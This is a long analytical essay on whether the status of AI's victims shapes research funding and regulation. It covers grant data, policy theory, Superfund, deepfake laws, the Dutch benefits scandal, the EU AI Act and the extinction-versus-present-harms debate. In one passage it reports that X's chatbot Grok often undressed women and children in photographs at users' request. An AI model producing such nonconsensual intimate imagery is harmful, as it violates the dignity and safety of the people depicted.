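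Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organizations received $500,000 each, and another $3 million went to a project to give communities a say in how people build and use AI. These first recipients had already shown they could influence the debate about AI. The coalition reserved $10 million more for an open call, arguing that the communities closest to AI's effects often have the clearest idea of what a fairer future requires.

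Spread evenly over five years, the $500 million pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because some of Coefficient Giving's commitments cover several years and the ten foundations might have spent some of the $500 million on these subjects anyway. The pledge also pays for work on education and the arts that has little to do with AI ethics research. Leading conferences accepted almost as many ethics papers as safety papers in 2025, so these two budgets are probably a poor guide to the overall amount of research. Universities and public science agencies pay for much of the research, while safety organizations also need money for computing power and competitive salaries.

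Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million in AI grants in 2025. Many of these grants support uses of AI, such as farming advice for smallholders, rather than efforts to reduce its harms. The foundation also gave the ACLU Foundation, a civil liberties organization, $500,000 for work that included testing for online discrimination.

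British government programs show a similar contrast in size. In the first round of the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, up to £1 million each, to address the risk that people may become unable to understand or control future AI systems. A separate program gave about £4 million to 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other essential systems come to depend on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). The second program could easily matter more to a patient in a poor district, though it funds research on how services fail rather than on the status of the people who use them.

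AI companies and their foundations fund both kinds of work. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 US community organizations in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each, and later added $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) offered another $50 million to nonprofits that use or engage with AI to serve their communities. The 2025 awards did not have to be spent on reducing any particular harm from AI, so they should not be counted as spending to protect poor communities from AI, even if many of the recipients serve poor people.

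How funders find applicants may affect which harms they hear about. Coefficient Giving has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant. It approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, just 12 days after the first conversation. It also thinks many people now at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Moving this quickly makes sense if dangerous AI is only a few years away. But someone who already knows the grantmakers probably has a better chance of getting a first conversation than a legal aid lawyer who handles benefit appeals. A funder could therefore miss the harms that lawyer sees without deciding that the victims matter less.

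### Repeating the medical test for AI

No known study classifies AI grants by who suffers the harm they aim to reduce. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), which examines US federal grant notices, sorts direct AI funding by activity: building or using AI tools, research, education and business opportunities. The closest study of philanthropy, *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements, worth about $410 million, from 23 funders. It found that many funders asked for technical products and that most expected researchers to consult communities only late in a project, after its scope was fixed. These documents concern using AI to solve social problems, so they don't show which of AI's own harms the funders want to reduce.

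Cabral and colleagues' method suggests what a dataset on AI harms would need.

| | Medical data | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to compare | 96 diseases | Dozens of specific harms, such as wrongly stopped benefits or wrongful arrests |
| Public or charitable effort | NIH grants | Government and foundation grants |
| Company effort | Industry trials | Published research and safety tests |
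| Amount of harm | Deaths | Number of victims, weighted by seriousness |
| Who suffers | Black-to-white mortality ratio | Similar ratios for race, income or country |
| Promise of research | Scientific publications | Publications and the quality of grant applications |
| Commercial incentive | Medical spending | Sales at stake and the risk of lawsuits |

The ratio would work as it does in medicine. If benefits wrongly cut off made up 6 percent of the AI harm poor people suffer and 2 percent of the AI harm rich people suffer, the ratio would be 3. A researcher could then check whether harms with higher ratios get less research funding than others that are equally serious and promising to study.

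Some spending data already exist. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists the purpose, amount, subject and location of each award since July 2017. Other records give less detail about the purpose. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) records $367,500 for the AI Now Institute, a research group, under the topic "Technology". It lists Europe and the United States as the places that benefit, but doesn't identify the people who would. By contrast, the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) describes an $800,000 grant to an institute that helps "historically marginalized groups" use data to argue for change.

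Both institutes also received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a shared fund whose founders include Ford and MacArthur. Researchers would have to avoid counting the same money twice, once when a foundation paid it into the fund and again when the fund paid it out. Some grants never become public. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants, relies on Coefficient Giving's published grants and gives no total for the unpublished ones.

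Someone would then have to sort the grants. Cabral and colleagues trained software to assign older NIH grants to diseases by their titles. In one test, about 88 percent of the labels it assigned were correct, but it missed about 40 percent of the labels it should have assigned. People could sort AI grants by reading the descriptions themselves, since Coefficient Giving's main AI fund has made only a little over 570 grants. They could start with Silva and Oduro's definitions of safety and ethics papers. Each grant would also need a label for its intended beneficiaries, because either kind of project can protect rich or poor people.

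Measuring the harm would be much harder, partly because incident databases depend heavily on news reports. For future catastrophes, the estimate also depends on the probability assumed. A 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, so $1 billion of research would be $10,000 per expected death. At a 0.01 percent chance, there would be 1,000 expected deaths and the figure would be $1 million. Two researchers who assume different probabilities could therefore disagree about whether the same budget is far too small or far too large. Comparing present harms only with one another avoids this problem but leaves out most of the money.

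The comparison would also need far more harms than the 24 broad risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated, because Cabral and colleagues' estimates were imprecise even with 96 diseases. Companies' effort would be hard to measure because they publish only some of their research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) analyzes which kinds of safety research companies have incentives to do. A similar analysis for everyday harms could help show whether foundations fill the gaps companies leave, as the NIH partly does for drug trials.

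Funders could help by giving researchers confidential access to rejected applications and reviewers' scores, which lists of successful grants leave out. They could also ask reviewers to score a proposal to audit welfare software, in an experiment similar to those on charitable giving. Half of the reviewers would read that the affected households were in the capital, and the other half that they were in the rural district.

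## Which harms regulators act on

A foundation can fund an audit of faulty welfare software, but only a government can ban the software or order officials to repay the families it harmed. Governments also run welfare systems, so they can cause this harm as well as stop it. Political scientists have a theory about which groups governments help and which they punish.

### Power and public image

*Social Construction of Target Populations* (Schneider and Ingram, 1993) starts with an elected official who wants to win the next election. The group affected by a policy may reward or punish the official, and its power to do so depends on its votes, money and ability to organize. Other people also react to seeing that group helped or burdened, and their reaction depends on the group's public image. Sorting groups by power and image gives four categories.

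| | Positive image | Negative image |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful | **Advantaged** (business, veterans, the elderly): generous benefits and light burdens | **Contenders** (the rich, big unions): benefits that few outsiders notice and burdens that look heavier than they are |
| Weak | **Dependents** (children, mothers, disabled people): sympathy but little money | **Deviants** (criminals, drug addicts): more punishment than achieves anything |

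Schneider and Ingram's theory separates political power from public sympathy, which "social status" combines. Children have no political power, but no politician wants to look indifferent to them. The theory predicts that officials will offer such groups, called dependents, symbolic policies that show concern but cost little. Agencies also tend to wait for dependents to apply for help, but seek out advantaged groups and encourage them to claim what they can.

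Officials can nearly always defend these choices as serving the public. To reduce infant deaths, a government could pay for the health care of women with high-risk pregnancies, restrict chemicals that may cause cancer, or prosecute pregnant women who use drugs. Each policy could plausibly serve that goal, but the first helps pregnant women and the last may send them to prison. An official's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of why the government chose one policy over the others, though it may still be true.

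A group's image can also change. Schneider and Ingram describe how some people saw AIDS patients as little better than criminals until the public learned that children, people with hemophilia and the basketball star Magic Johnson also had HIV.

The examples in the table were illustrations, and the 1993 paper acknowledged that nobody had studied how officials saw these groups. Nearly 25 years later, Kreitzer and Smith noted in *Reproducible and Replicable* that researchers had still not systematically sorted groups into the four categories or checked whether people agreed on where they belonged. Researchers were interested in the theory, though. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, found 111 empirical applications of it between 1993 and 2013.

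In *Social Construction (Continued)*, Lieberman, Ingram and Schneider argue over a more basic problem, Lieberman's charge that the theory is circular. Ingram and Schneider answered that they wanted to explain how a group's image shapes policy and how policy then affects how citizens see themselves and take part in politics. Such a loop could well exist, but a researcher who infers a group's image from how the government treats it will never find a counterexample. Researchers therefore have to measure the image before they look at the treatment, or at least separately from it.

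### Cleaning up hazardous waste

Hazardous waste cleanup is a better test than most policies because officials estimate the danger at each site before deciding what to do. After the Love Canal disaster, Congress created the Superfund program in 1980, which lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up the worst sites or make polluters do it.

The agency's spending did not closely match the danger. *How costly is "clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) examined 150 sites and found that most cleanups would prevent less than a tenth of one expected cancer case. The cost per case prevented was over $100 million at most sites.

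In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) examined how officials chose target risk levels at 130 cleanup sites. Political variables and common errors in judging risk largely explained the choices. Officials showed signs of anchoring (staying too close to an initial figure) and of overrating dangers that come easily to mind. They also gave the same weight to people who might someday live near a site as to people who already did. Politics affected the cost per case most at the least efficient cleanups.

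Political influence is one part of social status, so these results give the status hypothesis some support. But cancer is a narrow measure of harm. *The Superfund Debate*, a critical review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Hamilton and Viscusi's *Calculating Risks?*, points out that many old mines are among the most expensive sites to clean up, and that their main danger is nerve damage from lead. Counting only cancer cases could make a cleanup that protected hundreds of children from lead look like a waste of money.

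The evidence on residents' race and income is mixed and depends on which stage of the process a researcher examines. A site must first get onto the national priority list. *Superfund*, a 2007 study of listing decisions, found that a 10 percent higher poverty rate went with a 13 percent lower chance of listing, and a 10 percent higher minority population with a 2 percent lower chance. Yet sites in areas with more Hispanic or Native American residents were more likely to be listed, which a single ranking of groups by status would not predict.

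Burda and Harding (2013), in *Environmental Justice*, studied sites listed between 1983 and 2010, where the main engineering work took an average of 13.8 years. After adjusting for the type of contamination, they found that cleanups in Black, urban and less educated neighborhoods were slower in the program's early years, but that the gap shrank over time. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to consider environmental justice, and cleanups in poor neighborhoods then became faster. If the order caused the change, a rule about priorities can partly make up for residents' low status.

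Officials also choose how thorough a cleanup should be. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied EPA decisions at more than 100 sites and found that the agency would accept up to $40 million in extra costs at larger sites to burn contaminated soil instead of containing it. They found little evidence that residents' socioeconomic characteristics affected how the agency weighed cost against a more permanent cleanup.

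These results can all be correct. The EPA could treat every listed site alike even if poor neighborhoods had trouble getting their sites listed, just as a newsroom can treat groups A and B equally after most of group B's cases have dropped out.

### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people, made with AI. They can damage a politician's campaign or put a woman's face into pornography. If legislators mainly protect powerful people, and themselves above all, we would expect them to have passed laws on election deepfakes before laws on pornographic ones.

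| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Journalists report that a Reddit user is putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos |
| July 2019 | Virginia's ban on sharing sexual deepfakes takes effect |
| September 2019 | Texas's ban on deceptive election deepfakes takes effect |
| October 2019 | California passes separate laws on sexual and election deepfakes |
| December 2019 | Congress orders intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes |
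| October 2023 | Fake nude images of girls circulate at schools in New Jersey and Texas |
| January 2024 | Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X |
| June 2024 | US senators introduce the Take It Down Act |
| May 2025 | President Trump signs the act |

The early state laws don't fit that prediction well. Virginia banned sharing sexual deepfakes before Texas acted on election deepfakes, perhaps because Virginia already banned sharing real intimate images without consent and only had to extend the ban to fake ones. California's governor signed that state's laws on sexual and election deepfakes on the same day. Texas is the exception, because it protected candidates in 2019 but didn't make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of adults until 2023.

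Legislators also had early evidence about the victims. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent of them as pornography made without consent. Everyone targeted on the deepfake pornography sites it studied was a woman. That December, Congress asked for reports on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, but it didn't make sharing sexual deepfakes a federal crime for another five and a half years.

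Congress didn't pass a general ban on election deepfakes in those years either, so neglect of women may not fully explain the delay. Election laws face a harder legal problem because political parody is protected speech in the United States. In 2024 a federal judge blocked much of a new California election law on free speech grounds. The kind of harm may therefore explain part of the difference in how quickly legislators acted.

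The first known victims of sexual deepfakes were famous actresses. Their fame brought press coverage in 2017 but no federal law, so fame can't explain why Congress took up the issue when it did. In January 2024, a single post with fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

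Schoolgirls had more influence on the bill that did become law, the Take It Down Act. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Aledo, Texas, made fake nude images of her and spread them on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to have them taken down before she reached Senator Ted Cruz. Snapchat removed the images about nine months after they first appeared, following intervention by Cruz's office. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the act, and Berry campaigned for it along with Francesca Mani, a victim from the New Jersey school.

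Schoolgirls are a clear example of Schneider and Ingram's dependents, a group with little power and a sympathetic image. Berry's family also got a senator's attention, which most families can't do, but the law now covers victims without that access too. It makes sharing real or fake intimate images without consent a federal crime, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

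The act is more than symbolic, but it puts most of the cost on platforms and gives victims no public money. This fits Schneider and Ingram's prediction that officials avoid spending on groups without power.

The harm had also grown. Home Security Heroes, a consumer website, counted 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, about six and a half times Deeptrace's figure, though the two counts may have used different methods. New apps could make a fake nude from one ordinary photograph, so a boy with a phone could target any girl in his class. The number of victims, their average age and the publicity all rose at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which of them persuaded Congress.

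Melania Trump's support probably helped the bill in 2025, when the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Her support can't explain the bill's earlier progress, because the Senate had already passed it in December 2024, before she began to campaign for it.

Adult performers whose bodies are used in these videos get much less protection. A typical deepfake puts someone else's face on a performer's body without either person's consent. The act protects people whose face or another distinguishing feature is visible, so it usually covers the woman whose face was added but not the performer. Part of the reason may be practical, since it's hard to prove whose body appears in a video. But performers also have a worse public image than schoolgirls, and few legislators would gain votes by defending them.

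### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents of small children usually have a sympathetic image too. In the Netherlands, many of them lost it when officials accused them of fraud.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for childcare benefit and choose which ones officials should check. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. If officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, they could demand a whole year's benefit back, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

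The program was only one cause of this. Officials applied the rule about full repayment, and separate fraud teams investigated whole groups of families at once. In 2014 one of those teams stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, and fixing the software would not have helped them.

The families knew at once that the money had stopped, but not what they had supposedly done wrong or that thousands of others had the same problem. It took years for anyone to connect the cases. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency in Eindhoven, began fighting the decisions in 2014. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a report criticizing the tax authority's treatment of these families.

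In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo telling her superiors that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents. They didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reconstructed what had happened, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, more than six years after the payments in Eindhoven stopped.

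The software's role took even longer to establish. In July 2020, about seven years after the tax authority began using the program, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that its use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A lawyer, an ombudsman, reporters and politicians had done most of the investigating before any regulator looked closely at the algorithm.

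Low-income families and people with migrant backgrounds were heavily represented among the victims. The program's use of nationality is good evidence that status affected who was harmed. It doesn't show that status also delayed the discovery, because secrecy and a complicated benefits system would have slowed discovery whoever the victims were, and there is no similar error affecting rich taxpayers to compare it with.

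Political pressure over fraud probably made the delay worse. In 2013 Dutch television reported on gangs that brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded tougher checks. In Schneider and Ingram's terms, an accusation of fraud moved parents from "dependents" to "deviants", and the harsh repayment rule is the kind of punishment they would expect for deviants. They also thought deviants win most of their protections in court. In this case, the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019.

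The parents' public image then changed again, and so did the policy. By the end of 2020 the government was promising at least €30,000 to each wrongly treated parent. But new facts about the parents' innocence emerged as their image changed, so a politician who cared only about the evidence might have changed course then too.

### A ban and a delay in the same law

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The list also covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Developers of these systems will have to check their data for bias and arrange for human oversight, among other duties.

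Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In June the European Parliament and the EU's member governments approved amendments that delayed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If the hypothetical rural district were in the EU, its households would wait another 16 months for these protections.

Since December 2, 2026, the same amendments have banned the marketing and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal less than a year earlier, around the start of 2026, when users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women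 and children in photographs, and it often did.

Officials gave two main reasons for the delay. The first is that companies can't easily comply without technical standards. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

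The second reason is economic. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes the delay as part of an effort to make European businesses more competitive. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, presented the ban as a way to protect fundamental rights and human dignity.

The missing standards are a real problem, and a ban on using AI to undress people in images doesn't need a technical standard for data quality. But businesses also wanted the delay, and job applicants and benefit claimants, who seldom have lobbyists in Brussels, are among those who will wait longest for protection. Schneider and Ingram would expect officials to find it easier to postpone a burden on business than to impose one.

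Most of the people in the Grok images were ordinary women and children. Unlike most rejected job applicants, they were visible, because the chatbot posted many of the pictures in public. The contrast with the ban therefore doesn't show that officials rank Grok's victims above benefit claimants.

Victims have some protection in the meantime. EU law already restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects and forbids many kinds of discrimination, and the AI Act is supposed to add to those laws. The Dutch regulator used existing privacy law to fine the tax authority, but not until December 2021, eight years after the program came into use. New rules requiring checks before officials used such a program might have prevented the harm, while the existing laws mostly allowed punishment afterward.

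### The EU's list of systemic risks

The rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models took effect sooner, in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Companies must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which in EU law means a large-scale risk specific to these models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Schneider and Ingram predicted that governments would prefer gentle tools like this when regulating business.

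Under the code, companies must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but they largely decide for themselves whether any exist. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the main list. In March 2025 the drafters moved it to a list of additional risks to consider, and several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected that protecting fundamental rights was becoming voluntary.

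The Act's definition of systemic risk offers a legal reason for the change, but the Act didn't require the drafters to make it. Under the definition, a systemic risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination doesn't depend on such capabilities, which is also why most company safety frameworks leave it out. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks.

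In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues argue that whether an AI model is fair depends on how people use it. The same speech recognition model might caption a video or transcribe a court hearing, where repeated mistakes in transcribing one group's speech could affect a verdict. The model's developer can't foresee every use. Raman and colleagues would therefore require developers to disclose whom they supply, and businesses to test the model in the setting where they use it, rather than set a single fairness standard for all general-purpose models.

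They also say that AI rules are generally less specific about fairness than about safety and catastrophic risk. That's true of the code, but they go too far in suggesting that the AI Act's high-risk rules mainly concern health and safety. The Act lists hiring, credit and welfare as high-risk chiefly because of the danger to people's rights. The EU wrote rules for these harms, then gave companies and public authorities more time to comply. It did not give the developers of the most capable models a similar delay.

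### The UK institute's new name

British officials were more explicit about what they were leaving out. The UK's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, originally planned to study AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study AI's use in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

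Kyle's stated reason was that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe. He also said the institute's work would not change, so the announcement may have mostly described existing priorities. The institute still funds some research on AI in essential services.

Seriousness explains the choice of biological weapons over bias, but doesn't fully explain the choice of fraud. A single fraud usually hurts one person or family, and the average victim may lose less than someone denied a job by a biased program. But fraud is a crime, which gives a security institute an obvious reason to work with the police on it, while discrimination in Britain is mostly a matter for civil courts and tribunals.

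Public attitudes to the victims could also have played a part. Testing chatbots for bias is more controversial than protecting children from abuse or pensioners from fraud. The government ruled out work on freedom of speech in the same sentence as bias, and conservatives often raise freedom of speech as a complaint about AI. This looks more like an attempt to avoid political arguments than a judgment about minorities. Foreign policy is another possible motive, since three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris.

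British law forbids discrimination by software. In 2023 the government decided to leave most AI harms to existing regulators and asked them to apply a set of principles that included fairness. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the main regulator for discrimination, warned that year that regulators would need more money to take on the work.

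## Whether warnings of extinction take attention from present harms

The British government told its AI institute not to focus on bias and said that other risks were more serious. Several well-known researchers object to this kind of ranking. They argue that warnings about a future AI catastrophe, especially human extinction, draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

### The distraction charge

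Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru became widely known for testing software that classifies faces. The software misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 percent of white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Gebru later co-led Google's Ethical AI group and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

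In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, a book extract reprinted by AIPressRoom, Buolamwini argues that people who rank hypothetical catastrophes above existing harms divert money and "legislative attention". She supports a ban on autonomous weapons and doesn't oppose preventing deadly AI. But she points out that AI can also hurt people slowly, by denying them health care, housing or work, and that marginalized people face a greater risk of this. She adds that companies afraid their products could end humanity can simply not release them.

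Gebru thinks the warnings also serve the companies' interests. In Democracy Now!'s October 2026 interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she called claims of existential risk overblown. In her view, technology leaders advertise faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that they can escape liability under existing laws. Lennard (2026) similarly complains in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that data centers and AI in war are neglected.

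Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of movements they call the TESCREAL bundle, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the bundle's roots lie in eugenics. Their paper is the starting point for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The history of an idea can't show whether AI is likely to kill people, but it might help explain which outcomes the idea's supporters regard as disasters.

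Other critics make the argument about social status more directly. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those already at risk. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argues that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone that people who fear extinction often avoid structural inequality because they are wealthy, white or male, so they look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems.

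### The reply from severity

Hinton ranks the risks by how serious he thinks they are. He told Rolling Stone that the possibility of a much smarter digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In the same sentence, he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Fortune (2023) reported that he had also suggested AI might prove more urgent than climate change, so harms to minorities aren't the only ones he ranks below extinction.

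Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation*, a discussion from the week of the 2023 statement. Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League had just described false arrests and discrimination in medicine, and said that women had warned about such harms for years while the mostly white men now speaking out had ignored them. Tegmark said he strongly supported what she had said about these problems, but he refused to choose between addressing them and preventing extinction. He compared the distraction argument to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention, and added that "once we're all extinct", the other issues would "cease to even matter".

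Silva and Oduro quote the end of Tegmark's answer without the comparison to cancer and stroke, and they quote Hinton's ranking without his words about confronting bias urgently. This makes both men sound more dismissive than they were. But a ranking can lead to neglect even if the person making it cares about everything on the list, because a committee with time for one subject will usually take the one at the top.

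Petty agreed with Tegmark that the two sides should work together. But she said that ethics researchers hadn't been the ones refusing to cooperate, and that companies had fired people who warned about existing harms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the statement, then told Democracy Now! that he had worked on AI's social harms for years and that accusations of ignoring them were false. He said new regulations would help reduce all of these risks.

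### Counting expected deaths

The case for putting extinction first often rests on expected deaths, which are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. For a 0.1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the calculation is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Suppose present uses of AI killed 100,000 people a year for ten years, a million in all. Ranked by expected deaths, extinction would still come first if its probability were above 0.0125 percent (one million divided by eight billion). *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The reply relies on a similar principle from risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

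The result depends almost entirely on the probability, which people dispute by several orders of magnitude.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 5% | 400 million |
| 70% | 5.6 billion |

The median answer in an often-cited survey of machine learning researchers was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 70 percent among 89 people who had attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book, and people who go to such an event are not a typical sample. Both surveys asked about more than extinction. The Harvard question included severe disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future, so the last two rows probably overstate the deaths these respondents expected. Someone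 who agrees with Gebru might choose a probability well below the one in the first row.

A count of deaths also leaves out most of the harms that Buolamwini describes. It would omit the case of Mellow, for example, because she survived. Mellow is the pseudonym of an older Black woman, interviewed by a researcher in 2018, who was looking for housing in Los Angeles. Caseworkers entered her details into a computer system and told her that her "vulnerability index" score made her ineligible. Several appeals failed, and she got a review only after cornering a city official at a public event.

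To include Mellow, someone has to decide how bad her experience was compared with a death. Suppose it counts as one hundredth of a death. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, AI would have to put 800 million people through a similar experience to match the expected deaths, but if the chance is 0.0001 percent, 800,000 people would be enough. Someone who accepts this method and this weight could therefore put either harm first, depending on how likely they think extinction is.

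Even a correct total doesn't show where to spend the next dollar, because that depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. A research program that cut the chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 0.099 percent would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, but a program that had no effect on the risk would prevent none, however large the danger was.

### Where status could affect the ranking

Extinction would kill the households in the rural district along with those in the capital, and the multiplication counts each death equally. If two people agree on the probability and on how to weigh other losses, the victims' status can't change their answer.

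Status could affect the choice of weights. A well-paid researcher who has never gone hungry might underestimate what three months without benefits does to a family. Status could also affect whose warnings get attention. Hinton's warning put him on the front page of *The New York Times*, while Gebru lost her job after a dispute over hers. But Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and he spoke after ChatGPT had made AI a major news story. The comparison also concerns the status of the people giving the warnings, not the status of the victims.

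Chowdhury's explanation, that privileged people fear extinction because they have few other dangers to worry about, is plausible but doesn't fit easily with the white male effect. If privilege generally makes people less worried about technology, something else must explain why it makes them more worried about superintelligent AI. We also can't tell from people's wealth or race whether their fear is justified.

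Whittaker's argument is hard to test with extinction, because an event that kills everyone differs from present harms in its scale as well as in who suffers. A fairer test would hold the scale constant. Researchers could ask half of a group of policymakers how much they would spend to prevent a 0.1 percent chance of AI killing a billion people worldwide, and ask the other half about the same chance of a billion deaths in the poorest countries. If policymakers would spend more on the worldwide danger, the victims' status or nationality would be a likely reason.

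### People who can't lobby

Some philosophers use the argument about hidden victims to defend concern for future people. If people without visibility or power get too little attention, people who haven't been born yet probably get the least, because they can't vote, sue, hire a lobbyist or talk to a reporter. William MacAskill makes this case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a defense of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

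Counting future people can greatly increase the expected harm from extinction. Suppose another 100 billion people would live if humanity survived. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives, in addition to the eight million expected deaths among people alive today.

Many people don't count those who would never be born as victims of extinction, because someone who never exists can't miss anything, whereas a family whose benefits stop suffers a loss. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life is bad in a similar way to ending one. Today's harms can also affect future people who will exist in any case. For example, a child may grow up poorer because a program wrongly denied her parents a loan.

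Advocates can easily attribute their own preferences to future people, who cannot contradict them. Benefit claimants can at least object when a charity or an official misrepresents them.

Some powerful funders of AI safety, such as Coefficient Giving, also care about future people, although concern for people alive today may motivate much of their funding. Tegmark, for example, said that humanity could lose control within a few years. If he is right, people alive today are at risk, so the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations.

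### What happens to public concern

It is easier to test whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

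The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one subject, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

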